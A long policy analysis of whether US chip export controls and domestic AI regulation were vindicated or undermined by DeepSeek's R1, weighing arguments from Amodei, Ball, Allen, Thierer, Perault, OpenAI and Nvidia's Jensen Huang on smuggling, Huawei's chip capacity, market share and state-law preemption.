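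Ball's argument holds up better after R1 than Amodei's, because it allows for excellent Chinese models and doesn't depend on superhuman AI arriving by a certain date. It is weaker on military strength, because a government short of chips can give the army priority over consumers, and Amodei himself expects China to favor military uses. A letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), a congressional panel on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, cites reports of DeepSeek models in Chinese military hospitals and mobilization planning offices. Uses like these may not need many chips. The controls also don't limit the use of R1 outside China, where anyone can run its open weights on unrestricted hardware.

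If widespread use is what matters, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad matter as much as chips they import. The Foundation for American Innovation wanted Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud computing. The House had passed it in 2024, but the Senate had not. Amodei was less worried about renting because a supplier can cut off access at once, although the customer keeps any model it has already trained. He still thought that renting, at least on a large scale, had to stop eventually.

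### Smuggling and Huawei

Gregory Allen, who directs the AI center at CSIS and wrote its report, set two conditions for success. The United States has to prevent large-scale chip smuggling. It also has to stop Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and its manufacturer SMIC from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia's chips, which the Taiwanese company TSMC makes. Allen described both as exceedingly difficult.

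He found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, when Chinese companies could still buy H800s legally and had little reason to smuggle. By early 2024, industry sources told him, smugglers were moving H100s in bulk. Journalists at The Information interviewed people in eight networks, each of which had handled deals worth more than $100 million. Together, those deals were worth at least $800 million, which would buy about 40,000 chips at $20,000 each, or fewer if smugglers charged a premium. Some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and stuck them on other machines before inspectors arrived.

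The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million for all the goods it controls, of which chips are a small part. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded a unit that prosecuted companies for violating export controls. Allen thought the worst choice was to write aggressive rules with large loopholes and enforce them weakly, because the policy would then hurt the United States without slowing China down.

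Huawei had already obtained a large stock of chips. Government officials told Allen that TSMC, dealing with shell companies, had made more than 2 million dies, or bare chips, for Huawei's Ascend 910B. Each Ascend 910C uses two of them, and about a quarter of the 910Cs fail during assembly, so the dies would yield about 750,000 working 910Cs. DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C delivers about 60% of an H100's performance in inference, so the stock would match about 450,000 H100s for that purpose. The largest American cluster at the time, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000.

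SMIC was also expanding and expected to process 50,000 wafers a month on its most advanced production line by the end of 2025. A wafer holds about 80 of Huawei's dies, and only one in five worked fully. Even so, the line could yield 400,000 910Cs a month before assembly losses if Huawei used all of it for AI chips, which Allen considered unlikely. Part of the growth came from a gap in the controls on manufacturing equipment. The United States banned sales of some American tools only to certain buyers in China, so two other Chinese companies bought them, promising to make less advanced chips, and later sold them to SMIC.

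Allen therefore expected China to have millions of AI chips within a year or two, the outcome Amodei hoped to prevent, but he took comfort in the chips' limitations. Ascend chips were much worse than Nvidia's for training, engineers struggled to make large numbers of them work together, and DeepSeek had judged that Huawei's software was years away from being a real alternative. Allen's revision makes the case for controls depend less on how many chips China has than on how good they are and how well they work together.

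### The argument in Congress

Allen repeated his warnings on April 8, 2025, before a subcommittee of the House science committee. In his written testimony, *DeepSeek: A Deep Dive*, he called Huawei's progress a greater challenge to American leadership than DeepSeek. He also asked members to consider where China might be if American policy had been different, CyberScoop reported. The controls should be judged against that alternative, but nobody can observe it directly.

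Tim Fist (2025), of the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, told the same hearing that comparisons with Sputnik were misleading. The Soviet Union had taken the lead with its own technology, while DeepSeek had used American chips to make models about eight months behind the best American ones. He argued that this dependence gives Washington leverage and that the export controls, despite their gaps and flaws, are "the main — and perhaps only — obstacle" to Chinese parity in AI. His only citation for that claim was an earlier paper from his own institute. Most of his testimony dealt with research, energy and talent, because he thought the United States would have to compete even with controls in place. He also wanted the government to hire technical experts who could assess foreign models and chips before they made headlines. Another witness, Adam Thierer of the R Street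 Institute, drew a lesson about domestic regulation.

Eight days later the House Select Committee on the CCP published its own investigation, *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), which describes DeepSeek as a profound threat to national security. The committee concluded that the app sends Americans' data to China, that the model censors its answers as Chinese law requires, and that DeepSeek very probably distilled American models. It also found that DeepSeek "reportedly" used tens of thousands of chips that were then restricted. The committee called for wider controls and better enforcement. Its proposals included more money for BIS and rewards for people who report violations, according to a summary by the law firm Mintz, *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025).

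The committee's finding about chips is limited evidence that DeepSeek evaded export controls. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the committee's figure of at least 60,000 processors came from SemiAnalysis, so it does not independently confirm that firm's earlier estimate. The chips restricted as of April 2025 also included H800s, which had once been legal to sell, and H20s, for which the Commerce Department began requiring a license only that month. The committee's own press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), describes evasion of the controls only as a possibility. The case for closing loopholes does not depend on illegal purchases, however. In the 2026 letter, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote that Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek train efficiently on H800s while treating it as an ordinary civilian customer.

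Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had already introduced a far more sweeping bill on January 29, which would separate American and Chinese AI almost completely. His office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025) presents the bill as following the release of DeepSeek's model and quotes him as saying that money and data flowing into Chinese AI would ultimately work against the United States.

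The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* would ban imports of AI technology from China and exports to it after 180 days. It defines that technology as anything that "could be used to contribute" to AI capabilities, including hard drives and operating systems. Americans could not do AI research in China or with any Chinese university or company, or exchange research information directly with China. Those who broke the research ban would face fines of up to $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies and universities, which would also lose their federal contracts and grants. After a year, Americans could no longer invest in Chinese AI companies that assist the military, surveillance or human rights abuses.

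Read literally, the bill would stop Americans from downloading R1 and perhaps from obtaining DeepSeek's papers directly from China. This would undercut one of Allen's arguments for controls, that American companies gain more than China from DeepSeek's published methods because they can apply them to many more chips. It would also rule out Amodei's idea of selling China access to powerful models for medicine and energy while refusing military requests. Ritwik Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, warned that the bill could damage American technical dominance instead of protecting it. The bill was still before the Senate Judiciary Committee in April, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senator Hopes Bill to Ban AI Exports to China Will Gain Momentum* (2025).

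### How long a lead the controls could buy

None of the analysts promised a permanent lead. Allen thought that even the toughest controls would keep the United States ahead by one or two years at most. Amodei also estimated two years at most, and thought China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years. He did not consider that a serious objection to controls, because he expected the critical period to come by 2030 at the latest.

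If the compute needed for a given ability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, a country with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the same ability about 20 months later (log 10 ÷ log 4 = 1.66 years). This rough calculation assumes that the country learns new methods at once and that its stock of chips doesn't grow. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues measured, the delay is about 15 months. With a hundredth of the leader's compute, these delays would only double. Faster progress in methods therefore shortens the lead that a given advantage in chips provides, though the country with more compute still has the stronger models at any one time.

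Much therefore depends on what the United States can do with a year or two. Allen hoped it would reach human-level AI first and then build more durable advantages. Amodei hoped to make the technology safe and negotiate international rules from a position of strength, but admitted it was unclear whether a unipolar world would last. Ball's goal depends less on this, because a chip shortage limits how much AI China can run for as long as the shortage lasts.

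The controls can also help China's chipmakers. Ball warned that the diffusion rule might make Chinese hardware more attractive to countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia argues that every chip it cannot sell in China creates demand for Huawei. When Schneider raised this argument with Amodei, Amodei replied that it was probably correct over 10 to 15 years. Allen's two conditions therefore conflict to some extent, since stopping the smugglers would give Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei.

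## The case that chip controls failed or backfired

Critics of the controls go beyond Nvidia's warning about Huawei. They argue that the controls failed to keep DeepSeek from building a near-frontier model, that a chip shortage pushed Chinese engineers toward methods they would not otherwise have found, and that the United States is handing a large market to Chinese chipmakers. People often make these claims together, but the claims are hard to reconcile, because if the controls made no difference to DeepSeek, they can't have caused the shortage that made its engineers so inventive.

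### A strong model despite the controls

*Sustaining U.S. AI Leadership*, which the think tank American Action Forum published soon after R1 came out, makes the simplest argument. It concludes that the controls "have fallen short of their objectives" because they limit only compute, while AI development also depends on research, talent and data. DeepSeek compensated by using its chips more efficiently and drawing on open-source models. American Action Forum therefore wanted the US government to invest in research and computing at home. It also warned that the diffusion rule, which put limits on about 150 countries, including allies such as Portugal, would cost American chip companies revenue that pays for their research.

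It makes two factual errors. It says that DeepSeek did not use export-controlled chips. The H800 was legal when Nvidia sold it, but by the time DeepSeek trained V3 on it, the United States had restricted the chip for a year. It also says that DeepSeek used two open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, to give R1 its reasoning ability. According to DeepSeek's own report, the company did the reverse and trained small Qwen and Llama models on answers from R1.

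The controls made no difference only if DeepSeek would have produced much the same model at much the same time had it been free to buy H100s. Amodei argues that without the controls, its chips would probably all have been H100s. That is evidence that the controls restricted which chips DeepSeek could buy, but not of how much this held back its models.

Whether the controls failed also depends on what they were meant to do. They did not keep China from making a near-frontier model, but they may still have delayed Chinese models, reduced their number or raised their cost.

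### Failed, or came late

One would expect a model like V3 if chip controls cannot hold back a capable company, but also if they can and officials closed the H800 gap only after DeepSeek had its chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a model had an 80% chance of appearing by the end of 2024 if controls cannot work, and a 70% chance if they work but came late. By Bayes' rule, the release of V3 multiplies the odds of the first explanation relative to the second by 80/70, or about 1.14. Someone who considered the two equally likely should then give the first a probability of only about 53%. The release is much stronger evidence against the belief that the 2022 rules were already working.

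Better evidence would come from a company that had to rely on the chips it could get after October 2023. The controls would look futile if it kept up with the American frontier as its older chips aged, but if it fell behind, the delay would seem the better explanation for V3.

Critics can fairly answer that controls which repeatedly come too late have failed. CSIS partly concedes this. It concludes that DeepSeek's success reflects failures in how the government first carried out the controls, but that the controls can still play a critical role. The disagreement is then about whether Washington can carry them out better, and V3 provides little evidence on that question.

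### Whether scarcity produced better methods

Nine days after R1's release, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) claimed that the controls "may actually be accelerating" China's progress. It reasons that American companies can get better results by adding more chips, so they feel less pressure to use each one well. Chinese engineers can't do that, so they look for efficient methods. Once China can also make leading-edge chips, which the article treats as inevitable, it will have both plentiful computing and the habit of using it sparingly. The argument depends on DeepSeek's cost figures being accurate, and they have held up well. Brookings discloses that its donors include Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and says that donations do not influence its findings.

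*How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*, from the University of Technology Sydney, presents DeepSeek's efficient training methods as a response to the chip controls.

Scarcity may spur ingenuity, but the controls backfired only if the resulting gains more than made up for the lost compute. What a developer can achieve depends roughly on its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If the controls cut a company's compute to a third, they help the company only if they also make its methods more than three times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. A smaller gain would offset only part of the loss.

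Amodei denies that the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations, which he attributes to very talented engineers with resources not far below those of their American rivals. He says every leading company, including those with plenty of chips, regularly finds ways to save compute. Many of these reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2, some by a factor of 2, and a rare few by a factor of 10. His argument relies on the unconfirmed estimate that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips. If it had only the 12,000 or so chips that are documented, it had much less computing power than he assumes, and the argument that scarcity drove its innovations is stronger.

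DeepSeek's methods are mixed evidence that the controls spurred innovation. The controls plainly were part of the reason DeepSeek wrote software to cope with a slow interconnect, but much of the benefit was to recover speed that an H100 would have had from the start. Eight-bit arithmetic and mixture-of-experts designs save money on any chip, so any developer had reason to pursue them.

Chip scarcity may have helped DeepSeek, but it was clearly not enough, because other Chinese companies faced the same rules and did not respond in the same way. Fortune (2025) describes China's big technology firms as trailing Silicon Valley for two years, releasing chatbots and running marketing campaigns, while DeepSeek concentrated on research.

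### What Liang Wenfeng has said about chips

Both sides quote Liang. In a July 2024 interview translated by ChinaTalk, he complained about the bans on advanced chips, but he also said DeepSeek studied new model designs to get more capability from limited resources. His interviewer noted that most Chinese companies copied the design of Meta's Llama. Liang said the compressed key-value cache began with a young researcher who was reviewing how attention mechanisms had developed, thought of an alternative, and worked with a team for months to make it succeed. Export controls play no part in that account. Anyone at DeepSeek could use the training cluster without asking permission, which would be surprising at a company desperate for chips.

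Liang estimated that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much computing power as the leaders. CSIS blamed the H800 for this, but in the interview Liang attributed a factor of two to model design and training and another factor of two to the use of data. The estimate therefore doesn't measure the harm done by the controls. It also counts against the scarcity argument, because 21 months after the first controls Liang still thought Chinese developers as a group were less efficient than the leaders.

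Liang sounded more worried in 2026. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reported on the minutes of a meeting with investors, though neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed that the minutes were authentic. In them, Liang traces every American advantage, in talent, models and applications, to computing resources. According to the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months, and the largest American models used about 800 billion parameters at a time, roughly ten times as many as China's best. DeepSeek could not afford to train a model that big even if it spent all its new funding on compute, so money had become a constraint as well as the chip ban. Liang was raising more than $7 billion at the time, which gave him a reason to tell investors that DeepSeek lacked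 only resources.

According to the minutes, DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had about a twentieth of their computing power. On Amodei's fourfold yearly trend, a twentyfold disadvantage should mean a delay of about 26 months (log 20 ÷ log 4 = 2.16 years), or about 20 months at a sixfold rate. If the figures are right, DeepSeek was doing better than expected from its supply of chips. More efficient use of computing power could explain that, and so could distillation from American models.

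The best support for the scarcity argument comes from an unofficial transcript of the same fundraising meeting, translated by The Low Down. Liang said of American companies' attention to cost that "because they don't have to do it, they don't develop the capability". He thought this might give Chinese companies an advantage in cost and products, but perhaps not a broader one. On the whole, his remarks are more useful to supporters of the controls, since he described the shortage as a handicap that efficiency had only partly overcome.

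### Nvidia and the Chinese market

Nvidia's objection is about who sells chips to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a forum in Taipei in May 2025 that "all in all, the export control was a failure", DW reported. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% at the start of Biden's presidency to 50%. Huang argued that the controls had given Chinese chip companies energy and government support, according to Fortune (2025). In November he described China as "nanoseconds behind America in AI" and said that the United States must win over developers, The National (2025) reported.

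Developers write software for particular chips, so if Chinese companies cannot count on Nvidia, they have a reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips. That makes Huawei's chips more useful to other buyers. According to the minutes of Liang's meeting, DeepSeek was tuning its models for Huawei's Ascend chips and using its own programming language to depend less on Nvidia's software.

Huang repeated the case before Congress in December 2026. In prepared remarks to two House committees, he warned that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market to expand in, and compared this to American losses in 5G mobile networks, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Two days later, in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee that the world should build its AI infrastructure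 on American technology. He was arguing for selling China some chips rather than for ending all limits, since he also said the United States should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country.

Nvidia has a lot of money at stake. It wrote down $5.5 billion of inventory after the government began requiring licenses for its China chips in April 2025, and on an earnings call that year Huang valued the Chinese market at $50 billion. At the Senate hearing, which also covered the smuggling of Nvidia's chips, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of having put national security at risk for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang testified that he did not believe Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China.

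The fall in Nvidia's market share does not by itself show that the controls helped Chinese chipmakers. If Nvidia sells 95 chips and Chinese companies sell 5, and the controls then cut Nvidia's sales to 5, its share drops from 95% to 50% even though its rivals sell no more chips than before. Supporting Nvidia's claim would require evidence that Chinese output grew faster than it would have without the controls.

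Pottinger (2026), a former deputy national security adviser who has written with Amodei in favor of controls, told Congress that Beijing was pursuing self-reliance regardless of the controls. He cited Xi Jinping's call for "extraordinary measures" in semiconductors and nearly $70 billion in subsidies that Beijing set aside for the industry in December 2025. Both came after the controls, so they can't show what Beijing would have done without them. But China had set up a national fund for chipmaking in 2014, eight years before the first limits on AI chips, so the controls did not create the policy, though they could have made it more urgent.

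In December 2025 the Trump administration partly tested Nvidia's argument by approving sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Officials had reportedly concluded that a large Huawei system performed as well as Nvidia's best, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), which disputed such comparisons. Beijing then urged companies to buy Chinese chips and held up about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, according to *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter before it stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

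This suggests that relaxing the controls now would not win the market back. It does not show whether Beijing would have been as wary if the United States had never restricted sales.

Huang overstated China's chip supply when he said in May 2026 that China "obviously has all the chips they need", in an interview covered by Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. He may have meant mainly national security, which he mentioned next, but the claim was wrong for AI companies. Kok and colleagues reported that by November China's top chipmaker was running at 98% of capacity and buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips.

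### The narrowing gap and the OpenRouter figures

By 2026 critics no longer had to rest their case on one company. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, argue that three years of tightening controls did not open a lasting gap, and that the gap in fact narrowed. They add, more cautiously, that the controls may have caused this by forcing China to build cheaper, open and self-sufficient technology. They wrote after the Commerce Department had briefly barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and saw the chip controls as a warning against restricting models too. (They also defend regulation at home.)

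Estimates of the gap vary widely. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two to three months, down from 12 to 14. Graylin is a senior fellow at the center that published it, so it is not fully independent of Graylin's work. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, cites independent measures that place Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, within one generation of the American frontier. According to a Brookings article on the two countries' AI strategies, the US has a clear lead, and both export controls and a lack of capital hold Chinese developers back. Liang's reported estimate of 12 to 18 months is several times the Asia Society's figure.

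Even if the gap did narrow, it might have narrowed faster without the controls. Chinese companies also still got much of their computing power from American chips. Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, and data centers abroad supplied roughly 30% of the AI computing available to Chinese firms, according to an analyst whom Kok and colleagues interviewed. The United States did not restrict renting from such data centers until November 2026. The trend is therefore ambiguous in the same way as V3, because it developed while the controls still had large gaps.

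Graylin and Rosenwasser also use data from OpenRouter, a platform that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of its token traffic in late 2024 to what they call a majority in 2026, "roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models". Developers can easily switch models on OpenRouter, so a rise that large is good evidence that many of them find Chinese models good enough for the price. The Asia Society also attributes the rise to low costs, and to demand from AI agents, which use many tokens.

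The two percentages have different bases, however. If the top models handled half of all traffic, 61% of their traffic would be about 31% of the total, plus whatever went to less popular Chinese models. Token counts also favor cheap models. If American models cost ten times as much per token, Chinese models with 61% of the tokens would earn about 14% of the revenue. The platform's data also omit people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, which understates American use, and companies that run open-weight models on their own machines, which probably understates Chinese use.

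OpenRouter traffic also doesn't measure how much computing power China has. An American cloud company can download a Chinese model and run it on Nvidia chips in Virginia, and its customers' requests will count toward Chinese models' share of the traffic.

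## The case that domestic rules hold American developers back

Within a week of R1's release, the debate over DeepSeek had extended from chip controls to domestic AI rules. On January 27, 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that R1 showed how competitive the AI race would be and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order. Sacks wrote that the order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", adding "Obviously not", according to Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*.

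The next day Sacks, who considered R1 comparable to o1, estimated the American lead at three to six months, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*.

Vice President JD Vance made a similar argument on February 11 at an international AI summit in Paris. He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He credited America's open regulatory environment for the country's lead. He also suspected that large companies ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. Most of his examples were European, such as the privacy law whose compliance costs had led some small firms to block users in the European Union.

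Vance spoke of "authoritarian regimes", as Mobile World Live's *VP Vance comes out fighting on AI threats* noted, but he named neither DeepSeek nor China. His warning about cheap, subsidized foreign technology would fit DeepSeek's free app, but his examples were security cameras and 5G equipment. He also promised to protect American chips from theft and misuse, so he was not asking for looser export rules.

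### What R1 adds to the argument

Together these statements amount to the argument that American rules could hand the lead to China, because the American lead is down to months and the rules delay American developers and raise their costs, while Chinese developers don't bear the same burden.

DeepSeek's releases are good evidence that the American lead is short. Ball recalled that when OpenAI showed o1 in September 2024, many observers assumed its methods were years ahead of any foreign competitor's. Fist put the gap after R1 at eight months, and Sacks put it at three to six months.

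The releases provide no evidence of how much American rules burden developers. DeepSeek's spending on chips doesn't show how many lawyers an American company needs or how long a safety test delays a product. The releases also don't show that Chinese companies escape such burdens. Meyer pointed out at the time that China had recently adopted extensive AI safety rules of its own, and R1 shows only that whatever rules DeepSeek faced did not stop it from releasing the model.

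Whether domestic rules could end the American lead depends on how much they slow American companies. Suppose the lead is four months and a new rule delays every American release by one month. The lead falls to three months and stays there. If the rule instead slows American progress by 5%, the United States loses 0.6 months a year, and its lead lasts nearly seven years. A 50% slowdown would end the lead in eight months. These numbers are invented, and making the argument requires real ones. R1 makes each month of delay matter more, but it isn't evidence that the delay would be long.

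The calculation also assumes that China's pace doesn't depend on America's. If Chinese developers make much of their progress by studying American methods or distilling American models, slower American progress would slow them too, and the lead would shrink by less.

### The federal order

Biden's order is a weak example of a rule that held companies back. Its requirement to report models would not have applied to V3 or R1 if an American company had trained them. It probably did not apply to o1 either. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that o1 used less than half the compute that triggered a report. Companies also had to report their largest computing clusters, but reporting a cluster takes little time compared with building one.

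According to Fox Business, the order also led to a policy requiring federal agencies to stop using AI tools unless they could show that the tools weren't harming the public. Companies may have lost some government sales as a result, but the policy did not limit what they could build.

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, made a better argument against the order in May 2025. He said it had laid the groundwork for audits, risk assessments and regulatory certifications, and had inspired state legislators to attempt the same, according to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*. By this argument, the order's main harm lies in the laws that states might model on it, which Trump's revocation did not affect. Trump had already revoked the order when Sacks cited R1, so anyone who wanted to use DeepSeek to change policy had to target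 other rules, and most targeted those of the states.

### State laws

Perault (2025) made this case on February 4 in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*. Matt Perault heads AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm whose co-founder had called R1 a Sputnik moment. He extended the comparison, writing that American policy in the space race "was not set by Texas or California". He wanted Congress to regulate how companies design and build AI models, while states would keep enforcing their general laws on matters such as consumer protection, civil rights and crime, including against people who misuse AI.

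Perault's main concern was small companies. A large platform may have hundreds of lawyers and can assign engineers to adapt its product to each state's law. A startup may have no full-time lawyer, and any engineer it moves to compliance stops working on the product. If complying with ten different laws costs $2 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue will hardly notice, but a startup with a $5 million budget could not survive. The point about fixed costs is sound, though Andreessen Horowitz has a stake in the argument because it invests in startups.

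DeepSeek's low training cost strengthens this case in a way that Perault did not mention. A compliance bill of $1 million would add 1% to the cost of a $100 million training run, but about 18% to the cost of one as cheap as V3's. If good models become cheap enough for small companies to train, compliance will make up a larger share of the cost. A law that applies only above a high compute threshold avoids this problem by exempting those companies.

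Perault argued that if state laws keep American developers from building competitive products, users will get their AI from other countries, and that DeepSeek's release showed this was already "our current reality". The app's success is evidence that Americans will use a Chinese product if it is good and free. But state laws can't have driven them to it, because almost none of the laws he was worried about were in force. The American lead had shrunk to months while developers faced very few rules. Light regulation was therefore not enough to preserve the lead, though this doesn't show that new rules would be harmless.

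Ball had raised a related worry a week earlier. He objected most to the bills on algorithmic discrimination, which he compared to the EU's AI Act because they rely on risk categories and paperwork. He noted that some state bills burden companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. He also expected state legislatures to compete with one another. If Texas created a powerful AI regulator, he thought, California and New York would not accept having less influence for long and would create their own.

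A law about hiring or housing decisions is unlikely to delay the training of a frontier model, but it could make a bank or a hospital slower to use one. That would matter a great deal if Ball is right that widespread use counts for more than having the best model. R1 provides no evidence about how fast American businesses adopt AI.

Opposition to these bills also predated R1. In December 2024, more than 20 groups wrote to Texas lawmakers opposing the bill there, according to Pluribus News' *Opposition to AI regulation is getting louder*. DeepSeek gave their campaign a new argument, but the early results were mixed. On the day of Perault's post, the Virginia House narrowly passed a bill to regulate high-risk AI. Industry was divided too. Google and Microsoft had signaled support for Colorado's law while asking for changes. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who was sponsoring AI bills, agreed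 that a patchwork of state laws was "less than ideal". He wanted federal and international rules instead, but saw no interest from the Trump administration.

### Open-weight models

R1 is much better evidence against one other kind of rule, limits on releasing open-weight models. Ball wrote that the ENFORCE Act, a 2024 bill, would have let the Commerce Department ban the release of the most advanced open-weight models and had nearly become part of the annual defense bill. Some government-funded proposals from AI safety researchers would have done the same.

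Once anyone can download R1, banning an equally capable American model no longer keeps that capability from anybody. People who want an open-weight model would use the Chinese one. Many do want one, because some regulated industries and government offices can't send their data to another company's servers. In January 2025 Meta was the only American company releasing open-weight frontier models, so a ban would have left Chinese developers to supply most of them.

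This reasoning applies only up to the level of the best open-weight model China has released. A rule that blocked the release of far more capable American models would still keep some capabilities from the public, at least until a Chinese developer caught up. Ball accepted that more capable models might one day be too dangerous to release, for example if they could carry out large cyberattacks on their own. Until such abilities appeared, he thought the benefits of release outweighed the risks.

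### Thierer's case for outrunning China

Thierer (2025), a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, combined most of these arguments in his testimony at the April 2025 House hearing on DeepSeek. He admitted that he was stunned by how fast China had caught up, since only ten months earlier he had told another committee that the United States was lucky not to have such a rival yet. He cited R1, but also said that Alibaba and Tencent had both released models that outperformed it within two months and that the Chinese startup Manus had launched a powerful AI agent.

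Unlike the supporters of chip controls who testified with him, Thierer did not think the United States could rely on them. He said that "we're not going to bottle up all Chinese AI advances" with trade restrictions from an earlier era. He was less dismissive in an essay attached to his testimony, where he wrote that limits on hardware "will still play a role, at least in the short term", because they make it harder for Chinese developers to match American investment. He wanted the Trump administration to revise the diffusion rule and thought Hawley's bill would backfire.

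Thierer reasoned that if the United States can't hold China back, it has to move faster itself, starting by removing obstacles at home. He asked Congress for a national framework that would either override or pause the almost 1,000 AI proposals then pending in states and localities. In February he had complained that neither Trump's new order on AI nor any recent proposal in Congress dealt with these state and local proposals. He also wanted more energy, more skilled immigrants and better-trained federal agencies, and he told conservatives that their attacks on big technology companies would help China.

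Thierer supported his claim about rules with the history of the internet. In the 1990s a Republican Congress and the Clinton administration agreed on light national rules for online business, and American companies went on to dominate the industry. This is a reasonable precedent, but only a single case. American internet companies also had far more venture capital than their foreign competitors, and we can't know how they would have done under stricter rules.

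Thierer also expected China to treat a treaty on AI safety as the Soviet Union treated the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which it signed before secretly building a huge program to make them. Only Western countries would then slow down. This is an argument against relying on promises that nobody can check, but it has little bearing on the rules that China imposes on its own companies for its own reasons.

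### OpenAI's submission

In proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan sent on March 13, 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that R1 mattered more as a gauge of the competition than for its abilities, which were at best equal to those of several American models. It concluded that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing".

OpenAI then argued that the 781 AI bills state legislators had introduced that year benefit China, because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. A state law may apply to DeepSeek's app, but a state attorney general will have trouble collecting a fine from a company based in Hangzhou.

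To solve this, OpenAI proposed that the federal government protect companies from liability and from state rules on the security of the most advanced models. In return, companies would voluntarily share what they knew about AI risks and work with the government on testing. OpenAI's example of such a state rule was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed in September 2024. OpenAI did not estimate what the other bills would cost, and the number of bills is a poor substitute for an estimate because most bills never become law and Ball had called many of these harmless.

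OpenAI, however, supported strict controls on chip exports to China. It suggested extending them to chips for large-scale inference and reinforcement learning, the kinds of computing that reasoning models like R1 need. It also described DeepSeek, which had grown out of a private hedge fund, as state-subsidized and state-controlled, but gave no evidence for either claim.

OpenAI also cited DeepSeek in its argument about copyright. American developers say they can train models on copyrighted works under fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. OpenAI argued that if Chinese developers could use all such data and Americans could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". It said DeepSeek's progress showed that the American lead was far from guaranteed.

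OpenAI's copyright argument uses DeepSeek only to make the issue seem more urgent. Nothing in V3 or R1 indicates that DeepSeek gained an advantage from copyrighted works that American companies couldn't use, and OpenAI itself wrote that Chinese developers probably had "access to all the same data". No court had yet barred OpenAI from using that data. Its warning is about what might happen if it lost the lawsuits copyright holders had brought against it, in which it had much to lose. The warning is also awkward because OpenAI was accusing DeepSeek of training on OpenAI's outputs without permission, even if the legal questions are different.

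### The moratorium on state laws

In his February post, Perault had also mentioned the option of a temporary ban on state AI regulation while Congress worked out a national policy. A bipartisan House task force had discussed the idea before R1 came out. In the spring of 2025, Republicans put a ten-year ban into Trump's large tax and spending bill.

Bills of this kind need only a simple majority in the Senate, but everything in them must relate directly to the budget. Cruz's version therefore included a new $500 million AI program that states could choose to join, and the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it met the requirement. Participating states could still keep laws that apply to all technologies, such as those on privacy and children's safety online, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*.

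DeepSeek had almost disappeared from the argument by then. The committee's release presents the provision as a way to "beat China in the AI race" and quotes 11 supporters. Only one of them, a group representing startups, mentions China, and none mentions DeepSeek. Most wrote about the burden of complying with many different laws, a burden that would be the same if China had no AI industry. Cruz relied on China more heavily, saying that any Republican who voted to remove the provision would be giving "a massive gift to communist China", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

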